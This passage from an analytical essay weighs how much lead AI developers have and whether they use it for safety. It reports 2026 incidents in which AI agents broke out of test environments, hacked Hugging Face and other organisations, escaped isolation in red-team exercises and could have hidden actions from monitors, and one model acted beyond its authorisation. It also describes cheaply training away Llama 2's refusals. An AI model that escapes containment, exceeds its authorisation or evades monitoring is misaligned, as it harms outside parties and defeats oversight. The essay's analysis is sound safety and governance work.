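| 3 | 1.9 | 8 months |
| 15 | 5.1 | 20 months |

Greenblatt and Larsen expect a multiplier of about 3 when AI first becomes transformative and about 15 when it can outdo human programmers. On these assumptions, a company that used up its lead at the earlier point would get less than half as much safety work done as if it had used it at the later point.

The stopping point may lie well outside this range. Larsen guesses, with 80 per cent confidence, that AI will by then speed up AI research by a factor of 5 to 100. By the same formula, a four-month pause would yield anything from ten months to more than five years of safety work. The upper figure is probably too high, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind capability research once the speed-up exceeds a factor of 15. Even so, uncertainty about what AI can contribute matters as much here as uncertainty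 about the length of the lead.

More labour also helps only up to a point. People have to understand the results before they rely on them, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect that to become the bottleneck. They would not normally go beyond the stopping point to get even better research assistants, because those systems would spend much of the pause waiting for humans to check their work.

Stopping late makes sense only if the danger before the stopping point is small compared with the danger after it. Greenblatt and Larsen concede that reaching that point probably involves a substantial risk of takeover, and they would accept some of that risk to have more time at the end. With an unusually long lead, a company could also pause earlier. Their advice also changes if security is so poor that China progresses mainly through leaks, because the leader would then lose little of its lead by slowing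 down.

### Why some of the lead has to be left over

The roadmap's pause uses most of the lead but leaves some for after the handover. The AI systems then in charge will still have rivals behind them and will need time either to make each new generation of AI safe while staying ahead or to find a way to hold the rivals back.

A company that keeps a small part of its lead when it pauses can stay ahead for months afterward. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that moves at the company's own ordinary speed. It pauses for five months, then hands over to its AI systems with a one-month lead. If those systems could match the rival's speed but lose a fifth of it to precautions, the lead shrinks by a fifth of a month each month and lasts five months. If the company had paused for the full six months, its AI systems would have started level with the rival and fallen behind at once. The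 remaining lead lasts longer when precautions slow the systems less, and work done during the pause can reduce that slowdown.

Greenblatt and Larsen would set the length of the pause by weighing the benefit of another month of safety work against the added risk of being overtaken. Signs that the AI systems are scheming, meaning that they deliberately deceive their testers, are a reason to pause longer, while strong competitors are a reason to shorten the pause. A company could easily face both at once, which would put it back in the dilemma Karnofsky described.

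The plan's two designers think a misaligned takeover is arguably its most likely outcome. They are trying to make the best use of a few months, which they regard as far too little time to achieve a high degree of safety. The company will sometimes have to go ahead despite substantial danger, because waiting is also dangerous, and it will never be very sure how large the danger is.

Much of the work is building tests, improving the AI systems until they do well on them, and checking that the improvement carries over to other situations. A few months may not allow enough rounds of this. Worse, the tests may have flaws that no one notices, so that the company hands over on time to systems it wrongly trusts. More time would allow more rounds, but it would help with unnoticed flaws only if the company used it to look for them.

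Greenblatt and Larsen also doubt that companies will act this sensibly. They expect companies to push capabilities too far too quickly while keeping humans nominally in charge for too long. The handover would then happen by default, as people became too slow to follow what their systems were doing. A company that never notices it has reached the stopping point won't use any of its lead for safety, however long the lead is.

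### Capabilities first

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, gave similar advice on timing in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). He too wrote for a careful developer called Magma. In his plan, Magma should scale up its systems aggressively until they meaningfully speed up AI software research. Until then, it should put most of its safety resources into preparation. After that, it should aim either for AI systems it can trust to replace its own researchers or for a long pause agreed with others. If neither is possible, it should be prepared to give up its place at the frontier.

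Clymer would change course once AI meaningfully speeds up research, which is earlier than the roadmap's stopping point. Greenblatt and Larsen begin to worry about scheming at roughly that level, but they would continue until AI can do the whole job. According to each plan, a month of caution is worth little at first and a great deal later, so a careful developer should save its lead for later instead of using it to slow down early.

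This reasoning assumes that a company can build up a lead now and use it later, but the leader's fast progress may also speed up its rivals. Its products and publications may help them, and its example may persuade investors to give them more money. If so, racing ahead means that everyone gets dangerous systems sooner, which leaves less time in total. Most of the safety in Greenblatt's own Plan A comes from slower progress overall, and a company following Clymer's advice would work against that.

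A plan to scale first is also hard for outsiders to check. Until it stops scaling, a careful company behaves much like a careless one, apart from its preparations. It then has to keep its promise to slow down at a time when its systems are more valuable than ever and its rivals are trying hardest to catch up.

### The gap to models that anyone can download

The best-measured gap today is between closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers usually take a new open-weight model's score on a test and find the earliest closed model that did as well. The lag is the time between the two models' release dates.

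yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, did this with an index compiled by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. That matched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the gap to the actual frontier was wider than the figure of 3.4 months suggests.

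The lag also grows between releases, so figures measured on release days show it at its smallest. If an open-weight model is 3.4 months behind on the day it comes out and nobody releases a better open model for three months, the lag reaches 6.4 months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At first, it found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, or about 7 points. For the period since January 2026, it puts the average lag at four months, or 8 points.

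Epoch has separately estimated that the best score rises by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the 8-point gap is about 6.4 months of progress, more than the reported four months. One likely reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. A new closed model can add several points to the gap at once without changing the date when closed models first reached the open model's level. The gap in points may be the better guide to how much a leader could slow down, because it shows how much work the follower still has to do.

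The gap between open-weight and closed models used to be much longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which used the WeirdML set of machine-learning tasks, open-weight models took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model four months later, though it had not fully caught up. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months based on outside data.

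AISI's own later comparison of hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

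Newer results do not continue the downward trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs. The models and tests differ from AISI's, so these results do not establish that the gap has widened again, but they do suggest that four months is towards the low end.

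The gap between frontier and open-weight models is roughly the longest lead a cautious developer could have. A company with enough compute to run an open-weight model can download one and get within four to seven months of the frontier without doing any research of its own. The leader's strongest competitors, which keep their best models closed, are probably less far behind.

### The gap between leading companies

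There is no published estimate of how many months the leading company is ahead of the second, but the available evidence suggests that the lead is short and unstable. According to the WeirdML comparison, two Anthropic models released in March and June 2024 were significant advances over GPT-4. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had surpassed both.

More recently, AISI built a multi-step simulated cyber-attack that a model has to complete from beginning to end. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish it. AISI's earlier evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already shown a step up in hacking ability. The test can't rank two models that both pass it, but their results do show that one company's advance was not out of the other's reach for long.

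In September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 53 points on a revised version of Artificial Analysis's index. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. The change probably reflects when each company chose to release the models it had, since Anthropic is unlikely to have gained several months on OpenAI in three weeks.

On Epoch's index, the frontier rises by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month, so a two-point gap represents roughly 1.6 months of progress, or about seven weeks. A company that wanted to stop for six months without losing first place would need a 7.5-point lead over a rival improving at that rate. That lead is nearly as large as the current average gap between closed and open-weight models.

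A two-point gap may also be too small to trust. Epoch publishes a range of uncertainty with each score, and one new test result could shift either company's score by a fraction of a point or more. With a gap this small, a company can't be confident that it has a lead it could give up by slowing down.

### The gap between the United States and China

The comparisons with open-weight models are some evidence of how far China is behind, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Both of the open-weight models in AISI's hacking study are Chinese. Judging by their results, published Chinese models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, and American companies make most of those closed models.

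AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. One test measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each of 41 security flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and could not complete the hardest stages. The report does not convert the difference in scores into months.

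Hacking is only one ability, however, and Chinese companies may have stronger models that they have not published, so the overall gap between the two countries is uncertain. On present evidence, the current lead appears shorter than the one or two years Amodei hopes for.

### Why the measured gaps mislead

All these figures depend on models that outsiders can test, while the argument is about what companies have in their laboratories. The figures therefore understate the lead of a cautious company that tests its models for longer than its rivals before releasing them. Suppose the leader tests each new model for four months before release and its rival tests for one. If the rival releases an equally good model two months after the leader, it seems to be two months behind, but it finished its model five months after the leader did.

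The leader can't see its rivals' unreleased models either. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay pointed out that one laboratory probably can't tell for certain that another is far ahead, because some important information about capabilities will stay private. For the same reason, a company planning a pause probably can't tell for certain how far behind its rivals are. If it pauses for five months because it believes it has a six-month lead, but the lead is actually three months, it will restart two months behind a rival that kept working at full speed.

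Followers can also look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models to do well on the public tests that attract attention. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, may add to this effect by copying the better model's visible performance more fully than its underlying ability.

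If the same factor applied to Epoch's average of four months, the real lag would be nearly eight months. But the private tests may overstate the lag. Some testers may run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly, which would make the models look worse than they are.

The amount of progress made in a month also changes once AI does much of the research, and this can help either side. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader's research triples in speed. If the follower gets the same boost only when its own systems reach that level, four months later, it remains four months behind in time. The gap in capability has by then grown to a year of ordinary progress, but the follower can cover it in four months because its research is now three times as fast too.

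Suppose instead that the follower gets the boost immediately, for example because the leader sells access to its systems. If the leader then stops, the follower makes up the original four months in 4/3 months, or about 40 days. Whether today's leads will be worth more or less when they are needed depends partly on whom the leader allows to use its best models.

Finally, the tests don't measure what Greenblatt and Larsen care about in the roadmap, which is when a system could take over AI research and safety work. A rival might match the leader at hacking but be a year behind on research, or the reverse, and an index that averages many abilities would not show it.

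### Leads needed and leads measured

The table compares the time each plan needs with the closest available measurement. The lead is too short for Plan B, even if the private tests are right and the gap on Epoch's index is really about eight months. Plan B would also require the leading American companies to slow down together. The lead is long enough for Plan C if the only rivals that matter rely on open-weight models, but the lead over the second-placed company may be only a few weeks.

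| Plan | Time for safety | Nearest measured lead | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: international agreement | About 10 years | None of comparable length | Time has to come from an agreement |
| B: lead secured by the US government | 1 to 3 years | Closed models over Chinese open-weight models on hacking: 4 to 7 months (AISI) | At least 5 months short |
| C: the leading company alone | 2 to 9 months (Greenblatt), or 1 to 12 in the roadmap | Closed over open-weight models: 4 months on average (Epoch AI), 6 to 7 on hacking (Epoch AI) | Long enough for the shorter versions of the plan |
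| C, against the second-placed company | The same | No direct estimate; a two-point gap on Epoch's index would be about 7 weeks | Probably too short for most versions |
| D: a small team inside a company | Almost none | Any lead, or none | No lead needed |

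## Are the developers in front cautious, and do they give up time for safety?

A lead gives a company time for safety only if its managers are willing to use it. Outsiders can't observe how willing they are, but the leading companies have published rules about when they would stop. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work in 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

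### The case for a careful company at the frontier

*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) lists a successful and careful AI company as one of four ways to lower the risk, along with alignment research, safety standards and information security. Karnofsky argues that such a company can be useful without being in front. If it is reasonably competitive and much more worried about misalignment than its peers, it can earn money for safety research and develop security practices that other companies can copy. It can also give worried researchers the experience and credibility to influence other companies or governments later.

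A careful company several months ahead of everyone else could put large numbers of its AI systems to work on alignment once they were roughly as capable as people. If the systems were no good at that, they might still produce strong demonstrations of the danger, which could make less cautious developers more cautious. Karnofsky thinks a small lead for cautious developers could grow into a large one this way.

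Critics object that another strong company speeds up the race. Karnofsky answered that a careful company could keep this effect small by never releasing anything more advanced than others had already released, and that it could probably still make large profits. Anthropic has not followed this rule, since some of its releases, including Claude Opus 5.5, have been more advanced than anyone else's. Releasing the best model may bring Anthropic money and influence that it can use for safety, but Anthropic then needs a different answer to the objection.

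### How competition can wear caution away

Karnofsky considers helping AI companies the trickiest idea on his list and the one that could do the most harm. He wrote that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a company can almost always argue for moving as fast as possible and putting fundraising first, so that it stays relevant and can do good later.

This argument is hard to resist because it may be right each time a company uses it. Skipping a month of testing does little harm while the systems are weak, whereas a company that falls out of the race could lose most of its influence. But a company that reasons this way for years may end up with staff who like speed and investors who expect it, and it gets no practice at stopping. Karnofsky sees no failsafe way to tell in advance whether a company's leaders deserve trust, but he thinks common opinion about which companies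 are more responsible has some value.

In 2023 he also hoped that less cautious companies would struggle to attract customers and talented staff, which would slow them down or push them to adopt standards of their own. By 2025 he expected Anthropic's rivals to find recruiting easier if Anthropic slowed down. Both can be true if researchers prefer a careful employer only while it is competitive, which would give a careful company another reason not to slow down.

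The same worry arises between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that trying to reach artificial general intelligence first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They add that apparent success can make people complacent. States now act as if nuclear deterrence will always work because it has worked so far, and companies and governments could make the same mistake about AI systems that have behaved well for years.

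Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race. If they are right, an American company that hurries because it fears a less careful Chinese rival may be helping to create that rival. Their argument gives a company less reason to slow down if its nearest competitor is also American, because that competitor could take the lead even if China holds back.

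### What Anthropic promises about its rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress.

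| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
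| A competitor is close and cannot make the argument, or the evidence is unclear | No promise to delay |

The first row describes a company rule based on the cautious-lead argument. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival that moves at its own ordinary speed, and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. Anthropic's promise would then require it to stop for up to four months, and it could resume with a two-month lead, much as Greenblatt and Larsen advise. But Anthropic does not define a significant lead, and it decides for itself whether it has one.

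The third row is the situation in which Karnofsky's Magma faces its dilemma. On present evidence it is the most likely one, since the leading companies may be only weeks apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises do not cover, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The first promise requires clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models, and a company without that evidence has no obligation to stop, however far ahead it really is.

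Anthropic clarified in July that it would not consider the rate-of-progress test met if AI were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress was constant or slowing for other reasons. Its models could therefore be doing much of its research before any promise to delay took effect, as long as they could not yet fully replace its researchers.

The promise in the second row gives rivals a reason to be careful in public. Anthropic hopes that if other developers take safety seriously and can show it, promises like these will help prevent an accidental race to the bottom. This could work between companies that each fear the other will cut corners, but it does little about companies that think the danger is imaginary, which Karnofsky believes are more common.

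Anthropic also promises that, whether or not it has a highly capable model, it will make a significant effort to match any much better safety measure a competitor adopts, if it can do so at similar cost. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

### From an unconditional promise to a conditional one

Anthropic used to promise more. It described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its precautions kept the risk below acceptable levels. That commitment did not depend on whether other developers took the same precautions. The new policy, first issued in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

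In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change and took significant responsibility for it. He acknowledged that the old policy had easily given the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the comments, he added that he had always seen such commitments as a step towards regulation and had generally mentioned escape clauses when he wrote about them.

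The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because, as GovAI explains, doing so would have triggered very costly precautions or even a pause. Two weeks before the new policy came out, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to develop a detailed case identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic said that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

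Under the new policy, a company that wants to keep going no longer has to convince itself that its model is harmless. It can instead conclude that its lead is not significant, which is easier to believe when rivals release strong models every few weeks.

A critic can read the change as the erosion that Karnofsky warned about in 2023, because Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure from less careful rivals. Anthropic wrote that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong precautions, "has not yet arisen". A defender can reply that if the company would have broken the promise under pressure, the promise gave outsiders false comfort, and that it is better to learn this before the critical moment than during it. Both may be right. Since April the policy has also included an explicit statement that Anthropic can pause whenever it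 sees fit, but the company could already do so, and this statement doesn't commit it to pausing.

### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent rule is in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), where the company wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this provision.

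Releases are public, so outsiders can judge whether the condition holds more easily than whether Anthropic has a significant lead. If every company followed the rule, none would become as careless as the worst one. But a single careless release could lower the requirements for all the others. The check on overall risk also becomes easier to pass as the rival behaves worse, because once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one with slightly better safeguards may add little to the danger.

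In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it announced it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November don't include a new version, so the provision about rivals presumably still stands.

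Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because the measures would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. All three companies have at some point reserved the right to do less for safety if other developers do.

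### What the companies held back in 2026

The table lists the main occasions in the second half of 2026 when a leading developer publicly said it had held back training or a release for safety or security. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

| Developer | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August |
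| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October |
| Anthropic | Training environments that it considered higher-risk | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| Meta | A model in its Muse series | Disclosed in September |

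OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, in which its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services. OpenAI says it immediately stopped runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August OpenAI also paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until that work met stricter security controls. OpenAI's own tests had suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under the company's Preparedness Framework.

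The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave OpenAI time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and expand its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company kept its largest run paused longer to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. Fortune notes that smaller-scale training, other research and customer product work continued.

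Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). It did not take very long. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Less than three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped again. During this pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its isolated research environments. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily use while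 hiding their actions from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and resumed on 1 October.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

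With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, OpenAI held back a finished model because of how it behaved. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, cites this decision and the company's training pause as examples of its caution, and says that its safety requirements slow its releases. But OpenAI did not stop releasing models. By early November, it had introduced GPT-6.1 Sol and published a safety report on GPT-6.1 Terra.

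Anthropic's pause also followed break-ins. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty security tests. It then halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused the riskier training environments, but it kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed the pause. Meta's delay is harder to assess. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed it to safety and security while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

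### Did a rival gain, and what did caution cost?

No rival visibly overtook OpenAI because of its pauses. OpenAI's August pause overlapped with Anthropic's, so each lost time while its closest competitor did too. In early September, Astra tied with Anthropic's best model on Artificial Analysis's index.

Anthropic did move ahead on that index during the second pause, when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. But OpenAI had paused only two days earlier, which is too little time to train and test a frontier model, so Anthropic would have released much the same model if OpenAI had not paused.

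Any real loss would also be too small to measure. At the frontier's usual pace on Epoch's index, a developer that stopped completely for 11 days would lose about half a point of progress, and slightly more if it stopped for two weeks. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so any loss was probably smaller still. These episodes are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a six-month stop, which would give rivals time to release new models and win over customers and staff.

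Permanent precautions may cause more delay than the pauses did. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If this overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, and compute were the only limit on its progress, the company would move at about 83 per cent of its former speed. It would lose two months of progress a year, compared with less than one month for the two pauses together. A two-month lead over a rival moving at full speed would last a year. The actual loss is probably smaller, because people and ideas also limit research.

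In a close race, a company that pauses falls behind its rivals at once, while monitoring slows it by only a few days each month, which it may be able to make up with better research. But monitoring is meant to catch a system that misbehaves, and it does not give researchers the months they might need to find out why the system does so.

### How these pauses differ from the one in the argument

OpenAI's pauses count as caution on the definition used here, at least to a degree. The company stopped valuable work, and it says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that cared only about speed would have fixed just the security hole its models had used and carried on. The pauses also contradict the most pessimistic view, that no company in a close race will ever stop first.

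But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training after something had gone wrong in public. By then they also faced the increased scrutiny that Axios describes, among other reasons to act, and carrying on unchanged would have been hard to defend. The company in the cautious-lead argument has to stop when its system has behaved well in every test and its researchers only suspect a problem. It would have much less evidence to show its investors and no outside pressure to justify the decision. No leading developer is yet known to have stopped for months on such grounds.

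Most of the work during OpenAI's pauses also went into containment: better isolation, tighter network restrictions and closer monitoring. Containment helps against misaligned systems, and engineers can finish this work in weeks because they can test whether a barrier holds. Finding out whether a model has hidden aims is less well defined, so the plans that depend on a lead allow months for it. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer to what the argument requires, because OpenAI judged the model's behaviour and gave up a release, although the model had visibly failed its tests.

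OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a rule, a company would stay stopped until it had produced the documents, instead of training until an incident, such as a model breaking out, made it stop. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, though, and it was still working on the framework that would turn its guidelines into rules.

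OpenAI's leaders do not think their own restraint is enough. Business Today reports that at the August briefing, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said it was urgent to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". This is Karnofsky's inaction risk. A company can use this risk as a reason to help others defend themselves or to keep its own pauses short.

### Are the more capable developers also the more careful ones?

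The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. They relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | C+ |
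| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | D range |

On this measure, capability and caution go together to some extent. The three companies with the best grades were also among the strongest in capability, while the three Chinese companies, which are known for open-weight models, were behind on both. But xAI had highly competitive models and a grade no better than those of the Chinese companies. None of the eight companies got more than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control, which is the area that matters most here.

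These grades support a modest version of the cautious-lead argument, that the companies in front are more careful than most of those behind them. But each top company's nearest rivals are the other two, which have almost the same grades, so the grades don't support the claim that a careful company is keeping careless ones out of first place. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI overtook it, the new leader would be about as careful by this measure. The stop would then do less harm than the argument assumes, unless xAI or another low-scoring company was also close enough to pass them both.

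The index is an imperfect measure of caution because it favours companies that publish a lot, and large companies can more easily write frameworks and answer surveys. It also predates Anthropic's new policy and all the pauses in 2026. A grade for documents may therefore be a poor guide to whether a company would give up months of progress.

The record of pauses is no better for ranking developers by caution. The most capable models are the first that can break out of a test environment and hack another company, so developers with weaker models have had less reason to pause. Disclosure also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times. A developer that has reported nothing may have safer systems or may not have checked.

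## What does a thief gain by copying the weights?

A rival that copies the leader's newest weights almost catches up at first, because both can run the same model. It may fall behind again within a few months, because it has copied one finished model, while the leader still has the people, methods and machines that produced it.

### What the files allow

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, the weights of the best model in early 2027 take up several terabytes. Its successor's weights take up about ten terabytes, which would fit on one large hard disk.

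To run a stolen model, the thief loads the weights onto chips along with a program that carries out the model's calculations. The weights don't include this program, but the layout of the weight files reveals much of the model's structure, and competent engineers could probably write a working version. Making it run fast takes longer, especially on a different make of chip.

The thief also escapes the restrictions the developer imposes from outside the model. A developer that sells access through its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe, but it can't do any of this to a copy in someone else's data centre.

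Other restrictions, such as refusing certain requests, are trained into the model and so are copied with the weights. But the thief can train them away. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Llama 2-Chat, whose weights Meta had published. With one graphics chip and less than $200, they cut the largest version's refusal rate for harmful requests to about 1 per cent. Newer safeguards may be harder to remove, but a thief can keep trying in private.

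Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, outside testers undo this by collecting public data on biological weapons and training the model on it. This is ordinary further training, which anyone with the weights and some chips can do.

In the race between developers, a stolen model is most valuable for research. A model that can write code and run experiments can do the work of extra staff, and it can produce artificial training data for the thief's next model. In *AI 2027*, the stolen model, Agent-2, triples the pace at which its maker improves its algorithms. The thieves use it to get the mixture of chips in their data centres to work better together, and within about a month they are using their chips almost as efficiently as the Americans.

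The value of a theft therefore depends on when it happens. Copying a chatbot gives the thief a product to sell, but copying a system that can do most of its makers' research could permanently speed up the thief's own research. In the scenario, China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, when security may have improved.

### What the thief still has to supply

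A thief who copies the weights still needs compute to run the model, and far more to run thousands of copies or train a successor.

The weights also do not contain the algorithmic secrets behind them, because they are the result of training and do not record the methods, the settings or the failed experiments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists weights, code and data as separate things to protect. A state may still get the secrets through spies. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have been passing on algorithmic secrets for years, since many are simple enough to explain in conversation, whereas copying the weights takes a large operation.

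Copying the weights does not give a thief the training data either. The leading company in the scenario pays the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers about $4 billion a year to record themselves solving long tasks. A thief gets much of what the model learned from those recordings without paying for it, but to train a new model from scratch, the thief needs its own recordings or substitutes that the stolen model generates.

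The leader also keeps its staff, who know how the model behaves, which tests it failed and what they still suspect about it. The thief could therefore be running a misaligned system without the monitoring tools and doubts that made the leader careful. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the Chinese developer suspects that its AI is misaligned in the same way as the American one, but it has less expertise in the problem and settles on a remedy that only looks right to everyone present. If the leader had already made its model safe, the copy would start out safe too, but the thief could undo that by retraining it.

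Finally, the thief does not get the next model. A developer's research is normally ahead of its newest finished weights, so the thief is slightly behind even on the first day. Agent-2's maker updates it daily, so the stolen copy starts to go out of date immediately, and a month after the theft the company has Agent-3.

### How much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project

No AI developer is known to have caught up by stealing a frontier model's weights, so evidence about how much time theft can save has to come from other technologies. Historians have closely studied the case of the Soviet atomic bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave a Soviet intelligence courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested the following month. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

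David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that spies advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb built to the stolen design just over four years after the first American test. By Holloway's dates, the gap would have been roughly five and a half to seven and a half years without that design. Espionage therefore cut the American lead by between a quarter and a little under half, even though the Soviets had a working design almost from the start.

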